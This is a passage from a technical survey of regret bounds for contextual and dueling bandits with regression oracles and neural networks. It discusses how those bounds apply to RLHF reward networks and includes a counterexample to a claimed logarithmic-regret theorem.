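The conversion turns an offline error of $\beta$ into an online error of order $\sqrt{T\beta}$, and an example with only two actions shows that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. Putting this bound into SquareCB's theorem gives decision regret of order $(KT)^{3/4}\beta^{1/4}$, up to logarithms. (The paper prints $K^{1/4}$, but combining its two bounds gives $K^{3/4}$.) FALCON's regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\beta}$. For ten actions, 100,000 rounds and $\beta = 13.8$, the two expressions are about 61,000 and 3,700, ignoring constants. FALCON's bound is smaller because its proof compares whole decision rules without bounding the next-input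 error.

### Smoothed inputs

Some assumptions lie between independent inputs and inputs chosen by an adversary. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, let an adversary choose a new input distribution $p_t$ in every round, based on everything that has happened, as long as

$$p_t(z) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mu(z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

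where $\mu$ is a fixed base distribution that the learner can sample from. With $\sigma = 1$ the inputs are independent draws from $\mu$, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the adversary becomes unrestricted. This is the same condition that Qin and Zhang place on contexts, with $A = 1/\sigma$.

Threshold functions show how much smoothing helps. Each is 0 below an unknown cutoff between 0 and 1, and 1 above it. An unrestricted adversary can cause errors indefinitely by placing each new input inside the interval where the cutoff might still lie. If $\mu$ is uniform, a smoothed adversary can place an input in an interval of width $w$ with probability at most $w/\sigma$, so it can cause errors this way less and less often as the learner narrows the interval.

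The condition holds in one common use of a reward network, where a fixed language model writes sixteen answers to a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution and the network selects one. Whatever the selection rule, an answer is at most sixteen times as likely to be selected as it is under the language model alone, so $\sigma$ is at least 1/16. If the network selects a pair to send to a rater, the factor is at most $16 \times 15 = 240$.

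The bound weakens once the language model is trained on the reward. If the trained policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than the base model does, the whole answer becomes about 13,800 times as likely. Penalties that keep a policy close to its starting model on average don't limit this ratio for every answer.

Such large ratios hardly affect a learner with unlimited computing power. Block and colleagues show that its prediction regret exceeds the rate for independent data by only a factor logarithmic in $T/\sigma$. Large ratios affect computationally efficient methods much more. One efficient algorithm from Block and colleagues has regret that grows like $1/\sqrt\sigma$. When the ratio $1/\sigma$ is 13,800, this factor is 117, while $\log(1/\sigma)$ is only 9.5. They also prove that if an algorithm commits to a function from the class before each input, its running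 time must grow at least like $1/\sqrt\sigma$, up to logarithmic factors.

These algorithms use an offline oracle that minimizes a weighted training loss over the class. One of them calls the oracle only once per round and resembles retraining on all the data after each label, except that it adds random noise to the objective at inputs sampled from $\mu$. For moderately complex regression classes, its regret is of order $T^{2/3}\sigma^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm with the better rate, $\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, needs on the order of $\sqrt T\log T$ oracle calls per round, which is about 3,600 when $T = 100{,}000$.

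This result is more hopeful for retrained networks than the memoryless theorem, because it builds an online learner from ordinary-looking refits. However, the refits must come close to the global minimum, and some examples may have negative weights, so training must increase the loss on those examples. A standard reward-network fit does neither reliably. The paper also extends its results to contextual bandits, showing that if contexts are smoothed and the class is learnable offline, an algorithm that uses this kind of oracle has regret per round that goes to zero.

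### Independent contexts with changing rewards

Another relaxation keeps the contexts independent but drops the assumption of a fixed reward function. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) lets an adversary choose a different loss function for every round, provided that it chooses them all before the run begins. This could describe raters whose standards drift over a year, but it would not describe raters who change their standards in response to the model's answers.

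A regression oracle has no fixed target here because there is no single $f^*$ to estimate, so the paper uses a policy-optimization oracle instead. Given a list of contexts and a loss for every action in each context, this oracle returns the lowest total loss that any policy in a class of $N$ policies can achieve. The benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, and the learner can draw extra contexts from the same distribution as the real ones.

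After each round, the algorithm estimates the loss of the action it took by dividing the observed loss by that action's probability. It then adds random noise to the policies' scores at a random sample of extra contexts, and chooses actions according to how often each one belongs to the best-scoring policy. The main new idea is to adapt the amount of noise to each context and action by solving a convex optimization problem based on the past. Expected regret is of order

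$$\sqrt{KT\log(2N)}\;\log(2KT),$$

and the number and size of the oracle calls are polynomial in $T$, $K$ and $\log(2N)$.

The result improves on earlier algorithms of this kind, which had regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and settles the growth rate up to logarithmic factors. If we take the formulas literally, the improvement appears only in very long runs. With ten actions and a million policies, and ignoring constants, the new bound falls below the older $T^{2/3}(K\log N)^{1/3}$ only after about 78 billion rounds.

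The proof also requires the oracle to return an exact optimum, and the oracle's task is closer to the policy-training step of RLHF than to fitting a reward network. If preferences drift and the team keeps training a reward network on past comparisons, this theorem gives no guarantee for the resulting policy.

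## Wide neural networks updated by online gradient descent

No known conversion feasibly turns an ordinary deep network into an online oracle. A more direct approach is to prove that a network updated with one gradient step after each label is already an online oracle. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) states such a theorem for extremely wide networks, with prediction regret of order $\log T$. SquareCB's bound would then give decision regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. However, the theorem cannot be right as stated, because it would let a learner predict coin flips. An older result with prediction regret of order $\sqrt T$ avoids this problem and is the better guide to what gradient descent can guarantee.

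### Why width helps

Close to its initial weights $\theta_0$, a network's prediction is approximately linear in the weights:

$$f(\theta; x) \approx f(\theta_0; x) + \langle \nabla f(\theta_0; x),\, \theta - \theta_0 \rangle .$$

The gradient $\nabla f(\theta_0; x)$ then works like a fixed feature vector for the input $x$. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of their feature vectors. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly to change the prediction, so the approximation can stay accurate throughout training. Gradient descent on the network then behaves much like gradient descent on a linear model.

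Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, use this idea to prove a regret bound. Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and a smooth activation function whose slope and curvature are at most $C$. Only the hidden layer's weights change. After each label, the learner takes one gradient step and, if the weights have left a ball of radius $R$ around $\theta_0$, projects them back onto it.

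The curvature of $f$ in the weights is at most $C/\sqrt m$, and two points in the ball are at most $2R$ apart. A linear approximation is therefore off by at most $2CR^2/\sqrt m$. If the loss is convex in the prediction and has slope at most $L$, it is convex in the weights up to an error of $2CLR^2/\sqrt m$. The standard analysis of gradient descent, with this error added in every round, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\|\theta-\theta_0\| \le R} \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(\theta) \;\le\; 3CLR\sqrt T + \frac{2CLR^2}{\sqrt m}\,T .$$

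The bound holds for every sequence of unit-length inputs and every sequence of labels. The two terms are equal when $m = \frac49 R^2 T$. For 100,000 rounds, that means about 44,000 hidden units if $R = 1$ and 4.4 million if $R = 10$.

For deeper networks, the regret bound depends on how flexible the benchmark is. If the networks in the ball can fit arbitrary labels on any $k$ well-separated inputs, the bound grows like $k^3\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $T/m^{1/6}$. Keeping the second term at order $\sqrt T$ requires a width $m$ of order $T^3$, and the theorem separately requires $m$ to grow like $k^{36}$.

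SquareCB then has the same $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$ rate as with gradient descent on linear functions, if some network in the ball matches the true reward function. With ten actions, one hidden layer, squared loss and $C = R = 1$, the guarantee is uninformative for about the first 15 million rounds, because its main term exceeds the trivial bound $T$. At that point, the network needs 6.6 million hidden units.

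### Perturbed predictions and the claimed logarithmic rate

Deb and colleagues use the same update, projected online gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi_B\big(\theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(y_t, f(\theta_t; x_t))\big),$$

where $\Pi_B$ projects onto a ball $B$ around the initial weights. To improve on $\sqrt T$, they want each round's loss to have three properties. It should be nearly convex, it should have a unique minimizer, and it should grow at least like $\frac\mu2$ times the squared distance from that minimizer. With step size $\eta_t = 4/(\mu t)$, they then prove

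$$\text{prediction regret} \;\le\; O\Big(\frac{\lambda^2}{\mu}\log T\Big) + \epsilon T + 2\min_{\theta\in B}\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ bounds the slope of the loss and $\epsilon$ is the error in convexity. The last term is twice the total loss of the best network in hindsight, so the bound is logarithmic only if some network fits almost every label.

A wide network has many weight settings that fit a given label, so its loss has no unique minimizer. Deb and colleagues try to create one by perturbing the predictions:

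$$\tilde f(\theta; x) = f(\theta; x) + \frac{c}{m^{1/4}} \sum_j \varepsilon_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j}),$$

where each $\varepsilon_j$ is a random sign. The predictor averages about $8\log m$ such copies. On average over the signs, the perturbation adds $\frac{c^2}{2\sqrt m}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the squared loss (taken with a factor of one half), which amounts to a weak pull towards the initial weights.

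The theorem for squared loss has these conditions:

- Labels lie between 0 and 1 and have mean $h(x)$, where $h$ may be any function. Inputs have length at most 1.
- The network is fully connected, with a smooth activation function and random Gaussian initial weights.
- The NTK matrix of all the inputs has a smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0 > 0$, which rules out repeated inputs.
- The width is at least of order $T^4$. One lemma uses $T^5/\lambda_0^6$.
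- The projection ball has a radius of order $\sqrt T/\lambda_0$ in each hidden layer and of constant order in the output layer.

The version for log loss also requires every label to lie between $z$ and $1-z$ for some $z > 0$, which excludes labels of exactly 0 or 1. Under these conditions, both versions guarantee prediction regret of order $\log T$ with high probability over the initialization and the random signs.

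The bandit theorems assume the same conditions on the network and inputs, allow an adversary to choose the contexts, and use losses instead of rewards. NeuSquareCB combines the squared-loss network with inverse gap weighting, and its stated regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{KT})$ for a suitable $\gamma$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. NeuFastCB uses the log-loss network and a different action rule, and its stated regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{K L^*} + K)$, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best policy.

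### The logarithmic-loss reduction

NeuFastCB's action rule comes from Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*. Their algorithm, FastCB, answers a 2017 open question about whether an efficient algorithm can have regret that depends on $L^*$ instead of $T$, although it relies on a regression oracle and the original question asked for a classification oracle. If $b$ is the action with the lowest predicted loss, every other action gets the probability

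$$p_a = \frac{\hat y_b}{K \hat y_b + \gamma(\hat y_a - \hat y_b)} .$$

FastCB explores less when the best action's predicted loss is close to zero. For example, with three actions and $\gamma = 100$, suppose one action's predicted loss is 0.1 higher than the best action's. FastCB would choose that action about once in 23 rounds if the best predicted loss is 0.5, and about once in 1,000 if it is 0.01. SquareCB would choose it once in 13 rounds in both cases.

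This rule requires predictions that are especially accurate near zero. The analysis measures error by the triangular discrimination, which is roughly $(\hat y - f^*)^2/(\hat y + f^*)$ for small losses. Confusing 0.01 with 0.11 then counts about nine times as much as confusing 0.5 with 0.6. A bound on log-loss regret controls the total of this quantity, but a bound on squared error does not control it well enough. Foster and Krishnamurthy show that least squares can fail even with only two candidate functions. In their example, with $10^{10}$ training examples, the best policy's average loss is at most $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$, but with probability at least 1/10 the least-squares policy's average loss exceeds the best policy's by at least 24 times that amount.

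If the oracle's log-loss regret is at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{KL}}(T)$ on every adaptively chosen sequence, and the true loss function is in the class, then FastCB's expected regret is at most

$$40\sqrt{L^* K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{KL}}(T)} + 600\,K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{KL}}(T).$$

For a million functions and ten actions, the part of the bound that does not depend on $L^*$ is about 83,000. If the best policy never incurs a loss, total regret stays below that number however long the run is. After about 1.6 million rounds, this limit is smaller than the main term of SquareCB's bound.

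In tests on the benchmark from *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, FastCB typically did better than SquareCB, and most of the gain came from the log loss rather than the new action rule. This is encouraging for reward networks, which usually train on log loss already. The theoretical gain, however, requires a small $L^*$. If an action's loss is 1 whenever a rater prefers a fixed rival answer, and the best answer beats that rival 73% of the time, then $L^*$ is $0.27T$ and the bound is again of order $\sqrt T$.

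### Why the neural bounds cannot hold as stated

FastCB's theorem is sound for an oracle that satisfies its assumption, but the claim that the wide network satisfies it is flawed. Suppose each round offers two actions whose inputs have never appeared before, and a fair coin flip set each input's loss to 0 or 1 before the run. This problem satisfies the conditions for NeuSquareCB, since $h$ may be any function and the inputs are all different. If the inputs are also orthogonal, $\lambda_0$ does not shrink as the run gets longer.

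Earlier rounds contain no information about the new inputs, so every learner has an expected loss of 1/2 per round. The better of the two actions has an expected loss of 1/4. Every learner therefore has expected regret of $T/4$, which contradicts the stated $\tilde O(\sqrt{KT})$. Replacing 0 and 1 with $z$ and $1-z$ gives the same contradiction for NeuFastCB.

The prediction theorem fails for the same reason. Deb and colleagues prove that at a width of order $T^4$, some network in the ball fits all $T$ coin flips exactly. A learner that must predict each flip in advance has an expected loss of at least 1/8 per round under their version of squared loss, so its prediction regret is at least about $T/8$.

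The mistake seems to be in the step that combines a unique minimizer with fast growth. One label restricts the weights in a single direction, and the perturbed copies restrict about $8\log m$ more directions. A deep network has on the order of $m^2$ weights, so the loss is nearly flat in the remaining directions. The proof shows that any one direction is very unlikely to be flat, but this step requires that for all directions at once.

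Any correct bound must therefore include some measure of complexity. Deb and colleagues criticize two earlier algorithms, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, after showing that their regret bounds can grow linearly with $T$. These bounds are of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, where the effective dimension $\tilde d$ roughly counts how many directions in feature space the inputs occupy. In the coin-flip problem, however, regret does grow linearly. The bound from Chen and colleagues is also consistent with this, because a benchmark flexible enough to fit $T$ arbitrary labels has $k = T$, which makes $k^3\sqrt T$ larger than $T$.

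### Experiments with small networks

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six classification datasets: covertype, fashion, MagicTelescope, mushroom, Plants and shuttle. Each class was an action, and the reward was 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. The baselines were NeuralUCB, NeuralTS, a neural $\epsilon$-greedy learner and EE-Net, which trains a second network to estimate the benefit of exploring. After every 500 rounds, the experimenters raised the sampling rate of the class with the lowest accuracy to imitate an adversary.

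The 2024 conference version by Deb, Ban and colleagues plots regret over 5,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs. NeuFastCB had the lowest regret on all six datasets. NeuSquareCB was also consistent, while the baselines varied a lot between runs.

These results support the algorithms more than the theory. The networks had 100 hidden units, while $T^4$ for 5,000 rounds is about $6 \times 10^{14}$. They used ReLU activations, which are not smooth, and unperturbed predictions. NeuFastCB's labels were 0 and 1, which its theorem excludes. In a separate comparison, perturbing the predictions made little difference on these datasets. Low regret here is also compatible with the counterexample, because real classification problems, unlike coin flips, have structure that a network can generalize from.

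### The conditions for a practical reward network

The width that Deb and colleagues require is impractical. With $T = 25{,}600$, the number of comparisons between refits in Asghari and colleagues' periodic RLHF, $T^4$ is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ units per layer, billions of times the parameter count of either of Wolf and colleagues' reward networks. At that width, if $\lambda_0$ and the scale of the initial weights are about 1, the projection ball lets a hidden layer change by only about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ of its size, which is too little to register in weights stored as 32-bit numbers.

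The argument from Chen and colleagues is easier to adapt, because it uses width only to limit curvature. Consider any differentiable network, with weights that start anywhere and stay within distance $R$. Let $G$ bound the size of its gradient and let $H$ bound its curvature. The same calculation gives prediction regret of at most $3LGR\sqrt T + 2LHR^2T$. The curvature term is no larger than the other one if

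$$HR \le \frac{1.5\,G}{\sqrt T}.$$

The left side limits how much the gradient can change over a distance $R$. For 25,600 comparisons, the condition holds if the tangent features change by less than about 1% of $G$ during the run. A network that learns new features would usually violate this condition. Training only the last layer satisfies it exactly, because the curvature is then zero.

Unlike either paper's theorem, this version allows training to start from a pretrained transformer. Whether fine-tuning keeps a reward network's features that stable is an empirical question, and probably depends on the learning rate and the number of comparisons. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates it might still predict well.

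| Condition | Practical reward network | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Width of order $T^4$ | far narrower | fails |
| Fully connected, random initial weights | pretrained transformer | fails |
| Labels away from 0 and 1 (log loss, Deb and colleagues) | raters pick a winner | fails |
| One gradient step per label | one update per 64 comparisons, or a full refit | fails, but small batches cost little |
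| Projected gradient descent | usually an Adam-type optimizer, no projection | fails as written |
| No repeated inputs | the same pair may go to several raters | fails if pairs repeat |
| Weights stay where the network is nearly linear | depends on the training run | unknown |
| A nearby network matches the true rewards | unlikely to hold exactly | size of the gap unknown |

Small batches increase regret only moderately. If the learner updates once per $B$ comparisons, we can treat each batch as one round with a loss up to $B$ times as large. The $\sqrt T$ term then grows by a factor of $\sqrt B$, which is 8 for batches of 64. Decision regret grows by the square root of that factor, or about 2.8. Neither theorem covers a full refit every 25,600 comparisons, because a refit is not a gradient step.

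Chen and colleagues also restrict the choice of optimizer less, because their reduction accepts any method with a regret bound for convex losses. They name Adagrad and Adam as examples. Adagrad has such a bound, but Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in 2018 that standard Adam can have regret proportional to $T$ even on a simple convex problem. A guarantee for Adam therefore needs a modified version or extra assumptions.

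Deb and colleagues point out that realizability does not require $h$ to have a particular form, because a wide enough network can match any function on a finite set of $T$ inputs. But a class that can match any function on those inputs is too large to learn from $T$ labels. A useful guarantee also requires that some network with weights a modest distance from the starting weights closely approximates the true rewards. Pretraining might make this plausible, since a language model already represents much of what raters care about, but no theorem here establishes it.

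### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on neural bandits mostly still assume wide networks. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) requires the network to be wide enough to control the error in approximating the reward function, and *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) makes a similar assumption for pairwise choices. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a high-probability regret bound of order $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for exploring with several networks.

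The assumptions also appear in work on language models. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) runs its method on Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters. Its $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ bound is useful only if the effective dimension of the NTK stays small and the rewards align well with the kernel.

*Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) comes closest to fine-tuning. Its algorithm, Explore Twice then Commit, uses one exploration phase to fit the last layer and another to train all the weights by SGD. It then acts on the result without further learning, so its guarantee resembles an offline one. The analysis assumes that the loss is locally convex around good pretrained weights, rather than that the network is extremely wide. Regret is of order $(KT)^{4/5}$ if the number of actions is at most of order $T^{1/5}$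 and the last layer has at most of order $T^{2/5}$ features. For ten actions and 100,000 rounds, that is about 63,000, ignoring constants. If the learner trains only the last layer and the features are slightly wrong, regret includes a term of order $\epsilon_0\sqrt d\,KT$, where $\epsilon_0$ measures the misfit. With 100 features and ten actions, an $\epsilon_0$ of 0.01 makes this term as large as $T$.

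There seems to be no proof from 2025 or 2026 that a fine-tuned transformer, or any network that substantially changes its features, has sublinear online regret under adaptive queries. The literature is large, so such a proof could exist without being well known. Many papers, including *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, leave the question open and assume the oracle. Foster and Krishnamurthy recommend gradient descent as a practical heuristic where no provable method exists.

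## Dueling bandits: regression oracles for pairwise preferences

SquareCB and FALCON learn from a numerical reward for one action, but raters in RLHF compare two answers. A contextual dueling bandit models this kind of feedback. In each round the learner sees a context, chooses two actions, and observes only which one wins. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) showed in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* that an online regression oracle is enough for optimal regret in this setting too.

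A $K \times K$ preference matrix describes the preferences in each context. Its entry $P[i,j]$ is twice the probability that action $i$ beats action $j$, minus one, so $P[j,i] = -P[i,j]$. The matrix can represent preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot, because that model gives every action a score. For example, raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. All the entries off the diagonal are then 0.4 or −0.4, and no action is best.

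Regret therefore can't always refer to a best action. Best-response regret instead compares the learner with an opponent who knows the mean preference matrix $f^*(x_t)$ and the learner's probabilities $p_t$, but not its random draws:

$$\mathrm{BR}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^T \max_i \; \tfrac12\, \mathbb E_{(a_t,b_t)\sim p_t}\big[f^*(x_t)[i,a_t] + f^*(x_t)[i,b_t]\big].$$

In the cyclic example, a learner that always plays A loses 0.4 per round because the opponent plays C, while one that picks uniformly at random loses nothing.

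### From predicted win probabilities to a pair of actions

In Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, MinMaxDB, the oracle predicts an entry $\hat Y[i,j]$ for every pair. The learner then looks for probabilities $p$ that satisfy, for every action $i$,

$$\sum_b \hat Y[i,b]\,p_b + \frac{2}{\gamma p_i} \le \frac{5K}{\gamma},$$

and draws both actions independently from $p$. The sum is the predicted result of playing $i$ against the learner's own choices. The condition means that no action may clearly beat $p$, and that the learner may neglect an action only to the extent that it expects the action to lose.

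A solution exists whenever $\gamma \ge 2K$. By the minimax theorem, the proof can assume the learner knows the opponent's probabilities in advance. The learner can then copy them, with a little uniform exploration added, and two players with the same strategy tie on average. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find $p$ in time polynomial in $K$.

The per-round inequality takes one step. Let $z$ be the prediction error $f^*[i,b] - \hat Y[i,b]$. For any $z$, we have $z \le \frac{\gamma p_i}{8} z^2 + \frac{2}{\gamma p_i}$. Averaging over $b$ and using the condition on $p$ gives

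$$\sum_b p_b f^*[i,b] \;\le\; \frac{5K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{8}\sum_b p_i\,p_b\,\big(f^*[i,b]-\hat Y[i,b]\big)^2 .$$

The last sum is at most the expected squared error on the pair that the learner draws. As with SquareCB, the proof needs an oracle with a guarantee for adaptively chosen inputs. With the slightly looser constant $\gamma/4$, Saha and Krishnamurthy obtain

$$\mathrm{BR}(T) \le \sqrt{5KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(T)}$$

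for $T \ge 4K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(T)$, on average over the randomness in the labels and draws.

For a million functions, exponential weights has prediction regret of at most about 110 here. This is four times the limit for labels of 0 and 1, because labels of −1 and 1 make squared errors four times as large. With ten actions and 100,000 rounds, the bound on the learner's regret is about 23,500, or 0.235 per round. If regret reached that bound, the opponent would win about 62% of its comparisons with the learner's actions.

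In 2015, Dudík and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could be both efficient and optimal in regret. They had one algorithm with optimal regret that was too slow to run, and an efficient one with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. MinMaxDB is both efficient and optimal, provided that the class contains the true preference matrix (realizability) and has an efficient online oracle. Without realizability, the question remains open.

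The theorem requires only that the oracle's errors on each next input add up to a small total, so it also covers raters whose preferences drift slowly, if the oracle can track them. A team would need fewer labels than rounds. Once $p$ gives one action a probability of 0.9, at least 81% of rounds pair an action with itself, and those rounds need no label.

### From win probabilities to reward differences

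MinMaxDB measures regret in win probabilities, but many other proofs need accurate reward differences. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds with true difference $d^*$ and predicted difference $\hat d$, both at most $D$ in size. By the mean value theorem, $\sigma(\hat d) - \sigma(d^*) = \sigma'(\xi)(\hat d - d^*)$ for some $\xi$ between them, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its slope is smallest at the ends of the range, so

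$$(\hat d - d^*)^2 \le \frac{\big(\sigma(\hat d)-\sigma(d^*)\big)^2}{\sigma'(D)^2}.$$

| Largest difference $D$ | Smallest slope $\sigma'(D)$ | $1/\sigma'(D)$ | $1/\sigma'(D)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 485 million |

With reward differences up to 5, a squared error in win probability can thus become a squared reward error about 22,600 times as large. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives a similar figure of over 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5, but that figure is the unsquared inverse slope at a difference of 10.

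The cause is saturation. If the true reward difference is 5 and the network predicts 4, the win probabilities are 99.3% and 98.2%. The squared error is 0.00013 in probability but 1 in reward difference.

Log loss reduces the penalty. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected excess log loss equals $\frac12\sigma'(\xi)(\hat d - d^*)^2$ for some $\xi$ between $\hat d$ and $d^*$. The squared reward error is then at most $2/\sigma'(D)$ times the excess log loss, or about 300 times for $D = 5$. In the example, the excess log loss is 0.0047, which is 37 times the squared error in probability.

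MinMaxDB avoids this conversion, even when we measure the reward its choices lose. If the best action's reward exceeds another action's by $\Delta$, its matrix entry against that action is $2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$. This function is concave for positive $\Delta$, so for gaps up to 5, $\Delta$ is at most 5.07 times the entry. The average reward lost per action is therefore at most 5.07 times the best-response regret. The learner's estimate of how bad an action is can be very wrong, as long as it correctly identifies the action as poor.

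### Asking for a comparison only when it could matter

MinMaxDB requires a comparison in every round, and raters' time is expensive. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents AURORA, an algorithm that selects the rounds in which to request one. Its model $f(x,a,b)$ gives the strength of a preference as a number from −1 to 1, and a known link function turns this into a win probability. Preferences must be transitive, so they cannot form cycles. This holds if $f$ is a difference between rewards, and a logistic link then gives the Bradley-Terry model.

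Each round proceeds as follows.

1. The learner keeps every function whose total squared distance from the oracle's past predictions, over the rounds with a query, is at most $\beta$.
2. It lists the actions that are best in the current context under at least one of these functions.
3. If the list contains one action, the learner plays it twice and asks nothing. The oracle does not change.
4. If the list is longer, the learner draws a pair from it, asks for a comparison, and passes the result to the oracle.

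In step 4, the learner draws uniformly until its estimate of accumulated regret reaches $\sqrt{KT/\beta}$, then switches to MinMaxDB's rule. For a model based on rewards, it can use inverse gap weighting instead of a solver. When the predictions are reward differences, inverse gap weighting with $\gamma/2$ in place of $\gamma$ satisfies MinMaxDB's condition exactly.

Let $\Delta$ now be the smallest strength, over all contexts, with which the best action beats another. Let $d_E$ be the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest list of inputs that each reveal something new. An input reveals something new if two functions nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but still differ noticeably on this one. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove

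$$\text{regret} \lesssim \min\Big\{\sqrt{KT\beta},\; \frac{K^2\beta^2 d_E}{\Delta}\Big\}, \qquad \text{queries} \lesssim \min\Big\{T,\; \frac{K^3\beta^3 d_E^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

If the best action always wins by a clear margin $\Delta$, and $\beta$ and $d_E$ grow at most logarithmically, then regret and the number of queries also grow at most logarithmically. The learner does not need to know $\Delta$. A related bound covers problems where only a few contexts have small margins. However, the number of queries cannot be kept this low in general. Any algorithm with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ needs on the order of $T$ queries on some problem with $\Delta = \sqrt{K/T}$, which is 0.01 for ten actions and 100,000 rounds.

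The link penalty enters through

$$\beta = \frac{4\Upsilon}{\alpha} + \frac{16+24\alpha}{\alpha^2}\log\frac{4\log T}{\delta},$$

where $\Upsilon$ bounds the oracle's prediction regret and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link. The paper confines preference strengths to between −1 and 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.197 for a logistic link. Reward differences up to 5 would reduce it to 0.0066 and increase $1/\alpha^2$ about 875-fold. Since the query bound contains $\beta^3$, its promise of few queries would then be worth little.

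The oracle learns only from rounds with a query, and those rounds are chosen based on its own uncertainty. Even if prompts arrive independently, the queried ones are not a random sample. An online oracle's guarantee still applies, but a guarantee for ordinary prompts that relies on fresh data does not. The selection also makes realizability more important. If the class does not contain the true preferences, the list could shrink to a single wrong action, and the learner would stop querying in the contexts where it needs correction.

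### Keeping the comparisons informative

A comparison between two good answers is more informative about rewards than one between a good answer and a terrible one, because the logistic curve is steepest where the rewards are equal. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to remove the exponential penalty from the leading term of the regret bound. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, fits a reward function $\hat r$ to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood and takes the best action $a$ under it. It then chooses the opponent $b$ together with a reward function $r$ that fits the past nearly as well as $\hat r$, so as to maximize

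$$2r(x,b) - \hat r(x,b) - 2r(x,a).$$

This favours an opponent that $\hat r$ rates highly and whose difference from $a$ is uncertain. The coefficients ensure that the total reward lost by both actions is at most the error of $\hat r$ on the difference between $a$ and $b$, plus twice the error of $r$ on the same difference. The learner therefore does not need an error bound for the unknown best action.

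If both errors are at most 0.25, the two actions together lose at most 0.75. Their true rewards therefore differ by at most 0.75, and their predicted rewards by at most 1. The slope in this range is at least 0.197, no matter how large other reward differences are. The full penalty applies only to rounds with larger errors, and a version of the eluder dimension limits the number of such rounds.

For linear rewards between $-B$ and $B$ with $d$ features, the regret of SI-CDB is, up to logarithms,

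$$d\sqrt{BT} + \frac{d^2B^2}{\sigma'(2B)^2}.$$

The penalty is large, though it does not grow with $T$. With $d = 10$ and reward differences up to 5, the second term is about 14 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes it only after about 800 billion comparisons.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the leading term with another algorithm, GINOP. It chooses both actions at once to maximize the sum of their estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about their difference. For linear rewards, its regret is of order $2d\sqrt T + d^3/\sigma'(D)$. In the same example, the first term overtakes the second after about 57 million comparisons. They conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from rewards.

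Both algorithms rely on the in-sample guarantee and use an eluder dimension to limit errors on new pairs. In every round, they need an exact maximum-likelihood fit and then a search over all functions that fit nearly as well. Retraining a network by SGD provides neither the exact fit nor the search. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient oracle-based version to future work.

### Neural dueling bandits

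*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) makes the search practical by deriving the uncertainty from a network's gradients. In the theoretical version of its NDB-UCB algorithm, the network trains on all past comparisons at the start of every round, minimizing the log loss plus a penalty for moving away from its initial weights. The learner picks the action with the highest predicted reward and compares it with the action whose predicted reward plus confidence bonus is highest. The bonus is large if the gradient features of the two actions differ in a direction that earlier comparisons have not covered. A variant, NDB-TS, samples random rewards instead of adding a bonus.

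The proof uses a confidence bound on the error in the predicted reward difference for every pair of available actions in every round, rather than an oracle's prediction regret. For a sufficiently wide network, regret is at most of order $\tilde d\sqrt T/s$, where $s$ is the smallest slope of the link function and $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension, leaving out logarithms and a term for the size of the reward function. Verma and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1, which makes $1/s$ at most 9.5, but reward differences of up to 5 would raise it to 150. They also expect $\tilde d$ to be larger than in an ordinary neural bandit, since it counts the feature differences of all pairs of actions.

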